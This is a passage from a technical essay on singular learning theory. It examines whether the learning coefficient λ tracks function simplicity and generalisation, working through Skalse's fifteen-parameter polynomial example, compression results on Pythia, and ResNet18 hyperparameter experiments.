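The result also depends on the activation function, as the same reader pointed out. If we replace tanh with the identity, the network computes (a₁b₁ + ··· + a_H b_H)x. There is only one mode, λ is ½ at any width, and λ̂ gets close to ½ once there is enough data to detect that mode. Vaintrob agrees that the geometric interpretation of λ̂ works for linear and shallow quadratic models on highly symmetric tasks, and for models with up to about 20 parameters.

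### Singular values without a gap

Vaintrob's other example gives a more realistic target to a linear network, for which the exact coefficients are known. The network multiplies two matrices to reproduce a target matrix M. How hard M is to fit depends on its singular values, which measure how strongly M stretches its inputs in different directions. If M has low rank, many of its singular values are exactly zero and the loss is more singular.

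In trained networks, the singular values of weight matrices are rarely zero. Vaintrob reports that most fall roughly like i^(−α), with α between 0.3 and 0.5. Suppose M is a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix with singular values i^(−0.4), and the network is wide enough to reproduce it. Setting a singular value s to zero raises the loss by an amount of order s², so s is detectable when n is above roughly 1/s². By this measure, 17 singular values are detectable at n = 10, 316 at n = 100 and all 1,000 at about n = 250.

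We can't apply the low-rank formula here by treating all singular values after the 500th as zero. That would require n to be far above 144.3, so that the 500th is detectable from the data, and far below 144.5, so that the 501st isn't, and no n satisfies both conditions. A target with a large gap after its 500th singular value wouldn't have this problem.

In this example, every singular value matters once n is well above 250, so the true limit isn't astronomically far away. Watanabe's theorem then applies to a matrix of full rank. The theorem is correct, but its limit doesn't describe the approximate low rank that made the matrix interesting. Vaintrob adds that the low-rank approximation also gives the wrong growth for the free energy, but doesn't show the calculation.

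### Is λ̂ the coefficient of a simpler loss?

Zhongtian Chen and Daniel Murfet offer a way to keep the geometric interpretation of λ̂. In their work on sequence models, they split the data distribution into modes and show that λ̂ is insensitive to modes below a threshold. On their account, λ̂ describes the geometry of the loss for a simplified distribution without the weak modes, and the temperature sets how much detail remains.

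When a reader raised this work, Vaintrob praised it but thought it didn't answer the objection, because it still explains λ̂ by the geometry of a loss, although a simplified one. Vaintrob thinks that in large networks much of the volume comes from the widths of many directions at a finite scale, and that no singular point determines those widths.

The simplified-loss account works for K = w⁴ + 0.001w². At t = 100 the simplified loss is w⁴, and its coefficient of 1/4 matches the λ̂ of 0.25. The account gives no single answer for the power-law matrix, because every threshold gives a different rank.

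For the tanh network, the two accounts agree at t = 10⁶ but differ at t = 10¹². At t = 10⁶, about ten modes remain. Together they need 100 of the 128 available units, so the shop rule gives the simplified loss a coefficient of 5, which is also the limit from counting modes. At t = 10¹², about 39 modes remain, but the 128 units cover only 11 of them and part of a twelfth. The simplified loss then has a coefficient of 5.65, while the mode count allows λ̂ to reach about 19. A measured value well above 5.65 would count against the simplified-loss account. Testing this doesn't require 10¹² data points, because the expected loss can be computed directly by numerical integration.

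## Does a small learning coefficient mean a simple function that generalises well?

A small learning coefficient λ means that the prior mass near the true function shrinks slowly as the tolerance falls. This helps a Bayesian learner to learn that function, but the function may be simple or complicated by any other standard.

Hoogland's essay *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick* made a stronger claim. In a line that Skalse quotes in the comments on *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, it links complex singularities, fewer parameters, simpler functions and better generalisation, in that order, with two-way arrows. If λ measures the complexity of a singularity and 2λ counts parameters, the arrow from singularities to parameters holds by definition. The arrows from parameters to functions and from functions to generalisation can each fail.

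### Skalse's fifteen parameters

Skalse's objection uses a model with 15 parameters that learns polynomials of degree four. Murfet's reply lists which parameters must be zero for the model to output zero and which must multiply to 1 for it to output x⁴. The formula that fits his description is

f(x) = θ₁ + θ₂θ₃x + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x³ + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅x⁴.

The only training point is (1, 1), so the constant function 1 and x⁴ both fit it perfectly. Skalse regards the constant as the natural choice, but argues that λ favours x⁴ because more directions in parameter space leave that function unchanged. Murfet compared x⁴ with the zero function and wasn't sure which had the lower λ.

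If the inputs vary over an interval and the noise is Gaussian, the excess loss lies between two constant multiples of the sum of squared errors in the five coefficients. Each coefficient has its own parameters, so their contributions to λ add, and each contributes ½. A coefficient whose true value is zero gives a squared product such as (θ₄θ₅θ₆)², with multiplicity equal to the number of factors. Any other coefficient gives an ordinary quadratic valley, with multiplicity 1.

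So λ is 5/2 whether the truth is the constant or x⁴. The multiplicity is 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 − 4 = 11 for the constant and 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 1 − 4 = 7 for x⁴. At equal λ, the function with the higher multiplicity has more volume in the limit, and here that is the constant.

The constant 1 also has more prior mass than x⁴ at ordinary tolerances. If every parameter is uniformly distributed between −2 and 2, the coefficient of x⁴ falls within 0.01 of zero with probability 9.6%, and within 0.01 of 1 with probability 0.19%. The constant term is as likely to be near 1 as near 0. Polynomials with all five coefficients within 0.01 of those of the constant 1 therefore have about 51 times the prior mass of polynomials equally close to x⁴.

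Skalse probably counted only the ways of rewriting the nonzero coefficient. If five factors must multiply to 1, four of them can vary freely. But a zero coefficient leaves just as much freedom, because if one factor is zero, the other four can take any value.

With only the point (1, 1) in the loss, λ is the same for both functions. The loss depends only on f(1), which θ₁ always changes at the same rate, so λ is ½ at every optimal parameter. The posterior still favours the constant by a factor of about 51, but that factor comes from the prior mass, not the exponent.

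Hoogland replied that the example was pathological because every parameter has the same symmetries, such as moving along a hyperbola θ₂θ₃ = c. This isn't quite right either, because when c is zero the hyperbola becomes two crossing lines, and those crossings give the constant its higher multiplicity.

### A model that finds zero harder than x²

Skalse's general objection survives the failure of the example. Consider

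f(x) = a + (1 + b³)x².

If the true function is x², the optimal parameters are a = 0 and b = 0, and the excess loss behaves like a² + b⁶, so λ = 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3. If the true function is zero, the optimum is at a = 0 and b = −1. Because b³ has a nonzero derivative there, the loss is quadratic in both directions and λ = 1, which makes the zero function more complex than x² by this measure.

Other ways of writing the same family of functions give different rankings:

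| Model | λ if the truth is 0 | λ if the truth is x² |
|---|---|---|
| a + cx² | 1 | 1 |
| a + b³x² | 2/3 | 1 |
| a + (1 + b³)x² | 1 | 2/3 |

The rankings differ because a smooth prior on b spreads its mass differently over functions. If b is uniform between −2 and 2, the coefficient 1 + b³ has a 5% chance of falling within 0.001 of 1, but a 0.017% chance of falling within 0.001 of zero. As Skalse puts it in the comments, describing a function as having a low λ is a "type error", because λ also depends on the learning machine.

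Skalse also says that singular learning theory abstracts away from the prior and from the map that turns parameters into functions. Watanabe's theorems do have the same form for every such map, but the value of λ depends on both the map and the prior. So we can use the theory to tell how hard a given truth is for a given model to learn once someone has calculated λ, but the theory doesn't identify which truths are easy for neural networks to learn.

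Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object, also depends on the programming language. Changing the language changes this length by at most a fixed number of bits, whatever the object. Hoogland conjectured a similar relation between the learning coefficients of the same truth in two model classes. Skalse pointed out that the first version of this conjecture was trivially true, because λ has a minimum and a maximum within each class. A useful version would have to exclude models like those in the table. In those models, a designer can choose which function to favour, and replacing b³ with a higher odd power bᵏ lowers b's contribution to that function's λ to 1/(2k).

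### Where λ does follow simplicity

Neural networks give the arrow from parameters to functions better support. Hoogland's example is a ReLU network with one input, whose output consists of straight pieces joined at corners. If two neighbouring pieces line up, the corner between them can slide without changing the function. A small version is

f(x) = p + qx + a·max(0, x − t),

with the corner t kept well inside the range of the inputs. If the truth has a corner there, all four parameters matter and λ = 2. If the truth is a straight line, a must be zero and t is free, so λ = 3/2. The straight line is simpler in the ordinary sense and also has the lower coefficient.

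In factor analysis, λ also rises with the number of factors in the true distribution. A commenter on Skalse's post argued more broadly that λ is lower when a smaller network can represent the true distribution, because the spare units create extra free directions. For example, a network with four units has one to spare when it learns data generated by a network with three.

Skalse replied that this amounts to assuming the network's inductive bias matches the world. Carroll and Skalse both expect low λ to correlate with simplicity in neural networks. They disagree mostly about how much of this correlation the theory explains, because it depends on facts about the architecture that Watanabe's theorems don't provide.

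### One function with several local coefficients

The local learning coefficient, which researchers estimate at a trained network, is tied even less closely to the function, because it can differ between weights that compute the same function. Muta and Imaizumi consider a linear network that multiplies three weight matrices, with five inputs, hidden layers of three and two units, and one output. If one matrix is zero and the other two have full rank, the network outputs zero for every input. The local coefficient is 1 if the last matrix is zero, 3/2 if the middle one is, and 5/2 if the first one is. These values follow from the paper's general formula, although its worked example prints ½ instead of 1.

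All three networks compute the same function, so they have the same test error, and a lower local coefficient at one of them can't mean that it generalises better. The lower coefficient may still mean that parameters near that network do better on average, or that the posterior gives its neighbourhood more weight.

Muta and Imaizumi do prove a bound on test loss that involves the local coefficient and doesn't require Bayesian averaging. It assumes that the model can reach the lowest possible expected loss. For all parameters within a distance δ of an optimal parameter w₀, the test loss exceeds the training loss by at most

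96·√(2λLB/n) + Cδ² + η

with high probability. Here λ is the local coefficient at w₀, B is an upper limit on the loss near w₀, L and C are constants, and η is a margin that determines the probability. Until then, they write, the evidence linking the local coefficient to generalisation had been empirical.

The bound is too loose to explain much. If L and B are both 1, the largest possible loss is 1, and the first term is below that only when n exceeds 18,432λ. For λ = 1,000, that is more than 18 million data points. The proof first bounds complexity by the rank of the Hessian and then replaces the rank with 2λ, which is never smaller. A bound using the rank would therefore be at least as tight.

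The assumption that the network is close to w₀ matters even more. Because the expected loss is continuous, any network close enough to w₀ already has a test loss close to the lowest possible value. The bound does not explain why training should end up near such a parameter.

### Can generalise and does generalise

In reply to Skalse, Murfet separated the question of how a model with very many parameters can generalise at all from the question of why neural networks in particular do so on real data. He thinks singular learning theory comes close to answering the first. The remaining open questions include whether the infinite-data limit is relevant, whether the variance condition holds, and how Bayesian prediction relates to ordinary test error.

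Skalse's polynomial has 15 parameters, so its BIC penalty would be 7.5 log n, but its λ is 5/2, the same as for an ordinary polynomial with five coefficients. The λ/n law therefore gives both models the same leading excess loss, 2.5/n. To leading order, the redundant parameters do not worsen generalisation, although Skalse expected them to.

Skalse also suggested extending the example to 500,000 parameters and 50,000 data points. If the pattern of products continues, 500,500 parameters produce only 1,000 coefficients, so λ is 500. If the law already applied at 50,000 data points, it would give an excess loss of 0.01.

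Murfet says the theory has not explained why neural networks in particular generalise. He restates the question using the average loss of one posterior draw, L₀ + (λ + ν)/n, where L₀ is roughly the lowest loss the network can reach and ν is the singular fluctuation. The question becomes why neural networks on natural data have low values of L₀, λ and ν. Skalse accepted that this reformulation was relevant and nontrivial, but thought that studying the map from parameters to functions was more promising. Murfet conceded that some readers, and some people at a meeting in Berkeley, had wrongly come to believe that the theory had answered the original question.

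The λ/n law applies to a predictor that averages over the whole posterior, with the true distribution held fixed. It doesn't rank two trained networks by their test error, and it doesn't imply that the loss is lower when the true function is simpler. For the model a + (1 + b³)x², the excess loss is about 0.67/n if the true function is x² and 1/n if it is zero, even though zero is the simpler function.

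Skalse calls the theory's guarantee of good predictions "a kind of Bayesian sleight of hand", because it holds only relative to the learner's own prior. Another commenter agreed that the guarantee is limited in this way, but thought it a substantial result. Both descriptions seem fair. The law gives the exact leading term of the loss incurred in learning a particular truth, but concluding that this loss will usually be low requires an extra assumption about the world.

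### Counting parameters and writing codes

In *My impression of singular learning theory*, Erdil gives a discrete account that in effect measures a function's complexity as minus the logarithm of the share of parameter settings that implement it. A function that needs only a few of the network's bits leaves the others free, so many settings implement it. Erdil expects this measure to approximate Kolmogorov complexity if the architecture is flexible enough.

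The implication from large volume to simplicity holds quite generally, as a commenter on Skalse's post explains. We can describe a function by describing the network's map from parameters to functions, then specifying the region of parameter space that produces the function. If the region fills a fraction p of the space, specifying it takes log₂(1/p) bits. So if a function's shortest program is 30 bits longer than the description of the map, random parameters produce the function at most about once in a billion draws, up to a fixed factor.

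The converse can fail, because a simple function may occupy very little of the parameter space, as the zero function does in the model a + (1 + b³)x². Even a perfect count would differ from λ, because Erdil's measure corresponds to −log V(ε) at one chosen resolution ε, whereas λ describes how fast −log V(ε) grows as ε shrinks.

Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, connect λ to actual codes. The sender first names a distribution from a finite list and then encodes the data with it. The list is fine enough to approximate every distribution in the model to within a tolerance of order 1/n. Distributions that occupy more parameter volume get shorter names. If the model contains the true distribution, the total length exceeds that of the best possible code by

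λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a bounded term.

A finer list would make the names longer without making the encoded data much shorter, while a coarser one would fit the data too poorly. Urdshals and colleagues say that the short names go to distributions that are simple according to the model's own bias, which need not match other notions of simplicity.

They also compared λ̂ with how far the Pythia language models, up to 6.9 billion parameters, could be compressed in practice. For each training checkpoint, they compressed the weights until the loss had risen by a fixed amount. Models with a higher λ̂ could generally be compressed less. When they compressed by storing each weight with fewer bits, the relation was close to linear over much of training.

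This supports using λ̂ to measure how precisely a network's weights must be specified, but it is weaker evidence about how simple the function is. Rounding the weights and sampling near them both test how the loss changes when the weights change, so we expect the two measurements to agree to some extent whatever the network computes.

### Short programs and robust programs

Troiani and Murfet showed that λ log n also appears in an upper bound on the code length under the Solomonoff distribution, which favours data with short programs. But the actual code length can grow more slowly.

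Whenever a program can specify the true distribution exactly, it gives the shorter code for large enough n. Suppose again that the model is a + (1 + b³)x² and the truth is zero, with the noisy outputs rounded to finitely many values so that the bound applies. Since λ = 1, the term λ log n is 13.8 nats, or about 20 bits, at a million data points, and it keeps growing with n, while the length of a program that contains the true distribution stays fixed.

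The term λ log n measures the information needed to specify real-valued parameters more and more precisely, whereas Kolmogorov complexity measures the information needed to specify an object from scratch. Murfet draws a similar distinction in his reply to Skalse, describing λ as a measure of the information needed to refine a parameter that is already almost right.

*Geometry of Program Synthesis* (2021) studies both quantities for the same problem, the search for a Turing machine that produces given outputs. It measures program complexity by the number of entries in the machine's instruction table (tape symbols times internal states), taking the smallest number among all machines that solve the problem. The λ of the search problem also depends on what happens when those instructions are slightly uncertain.

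For that reason, a longer program can have a lower coefficient. *Programs as Singularities* shows that error correction during a run makes many low-order terms of the loss vanish, which leads to upper bounds on λ. As a toy example, suppose a calculation gives the wrong answer with probability w, where w is uniform between 0 and 1 and the truth is that the answer is always right. The excess loss is −log(1 − w), which is close to w when w is small, so λ = 1. Now let the program repeat the calculation three times, with independent errors, and take the majority answer. It fails with probability about 3w², so λ = ½. The repeated program is longer, but its instructions can be less precise for the same small loss.

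### Gradient descent against the posterior

The λ/n law assumes a Bayesian learner. Skalse thinks gradient descent resembles one closely enough, while Murfet thinks the difference between the two is larger. The commenter who defended the Bayesian guarantee also thought this difference was important, and gave the example of networks that sometimes memorise modular addition even though a general solution exists.

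The diffusion model of Hennick and De Baerdemacker offers a way to translate between the two. Late in SGD training, the density of parameters in a small region settles to a multiple of

exp(−γL/D),

where L is the loss, γ is a friction constant and D describes how easily training moves through the region. D depends on the local learning coefficient and on a length scale ξ.

They tested this by training many copies of a small network on the "moons" data, two interlocking crescents of points. They grouped the solutions into clusters and used a sampler to estimate the posterior probability of each cluster. SGD ended in one cluster more often than its posterior probability would predict. After they adjusted the SGD distribution using ξ = 0.5, it nearly matched the posterior, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.009. They had chosen ξ by comparing predicted and observed SGD distributions, so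 some of the match comes from fitting.

The SGD solutions were also concentrated at low values of λ̂. The caption describes these as better generalising solutions, but the histogram shows only λ̂, not test error.

Another of their tests doesn't depend on the value of λ̂. The theory predicts that the spectral dimension, a measure of how much of the surrounding space SGD visits, is at most λ. They estimate this dimension as 2λ̂ times the slope of log distance travelled against log time. When λ̂ is also used for λ, it cancels, and the prediction becomes that the slope is at most ½. The test therefore checks only whether the weights spread no faster than in ordinary diffusion.

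The theory assumes large batches, a small learning rate and an approximate steady state, and it doesn't explicitly cover adaptive optimisers such as Adam. But the best-known experiments linking λ̂ to generalisation vary the batch size and learning rate.

### Learning rate, batch size and momentum in ResNet18

Lau and colleagues trained ResNet18 on the CIFAR-10 images and changed one setting at a time:

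| Setting | Range | Held fixed | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.005 to 0.2 | Batch size 512, no momentum | 30,000 |
| Batch size | 16 to 1,024 | Learning rate 0.01, no momentum | 100,000 |
| Momentum | 0 to 0.9 | Learning rate 0.05, batch size 512 | 20,000 |

They repeated each run with five random seeds. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and higher momentum went with a lower λ̂ and higher test accuracy. The training loss reached zero in most runs, so these differences couldn't have shown up in it. Adding momentum gave similar results for learning rate and batch size. Stronger L2 regularisation, which penalises large weights, also lowered λ̂. They removed the few runs in which the estimate was negative or the sampler diverged.

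The pattern is consistent, but it doesn't show that a lower λ causes better generalisation. Each training setting could affect λ̂ and test accuracy separately. Comparing networks that differ only in the random seed would be a stricter test.

The sampler's settings also affect what λ̂ measures here. In the learning-rate experiments, it took 3,000 steps of size 2 × 10⁻⁷, and Lau and colleagues averaged the loss over the last tenth. Suppose the sampler used all 50,000 training images as n, so that t = nβ is about 4,600. In a direction where the loss is ½hu², the contribution to λ̂ after k steps of size s is then roughly

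½(1 − e^(−k·s·t·h)).

With k around 2,850, this reaches half its final value when the curvature h is about 0.26. The sampler has barely explored directions with much lower curvature. The localising term alone would put the cutoff near 0.0002, about 1,200 times lower. On this estimate, λ̂ is roughly half the number of directions with curvature above a quarter, so it is close to older measures of sharpness.

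High learning rates are known to steer training away from sharp minima. Plain gradient descent with learning rate η can't settle where the curvature exceeds 2/η, which is 400 at the lowest rate in the table and 10 at the highest. The experimental results may therefore reflect the known link between flatness and test accuracy, with λ̂ measuring flatness. In that case λ̂ would still be useful for comparing these networks, but the results wouldn't confirm a prediction about the exponent.

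The λ/n law gives little reason to expect large effects on accuracy either. With 50,000 images, lowering λ by 100 reduces the Bayesian excess loss by 0.002 nats per image. Large differences in test loss between these networks would more likely arise because the networks compute different functions with different expected losses.

The correlation can reverse within a single training run. In the small networks that Chen and colleagues studied, λ̂ rose as the loss fell, so the network was more accurate at the end of training but had a higher coefficient.
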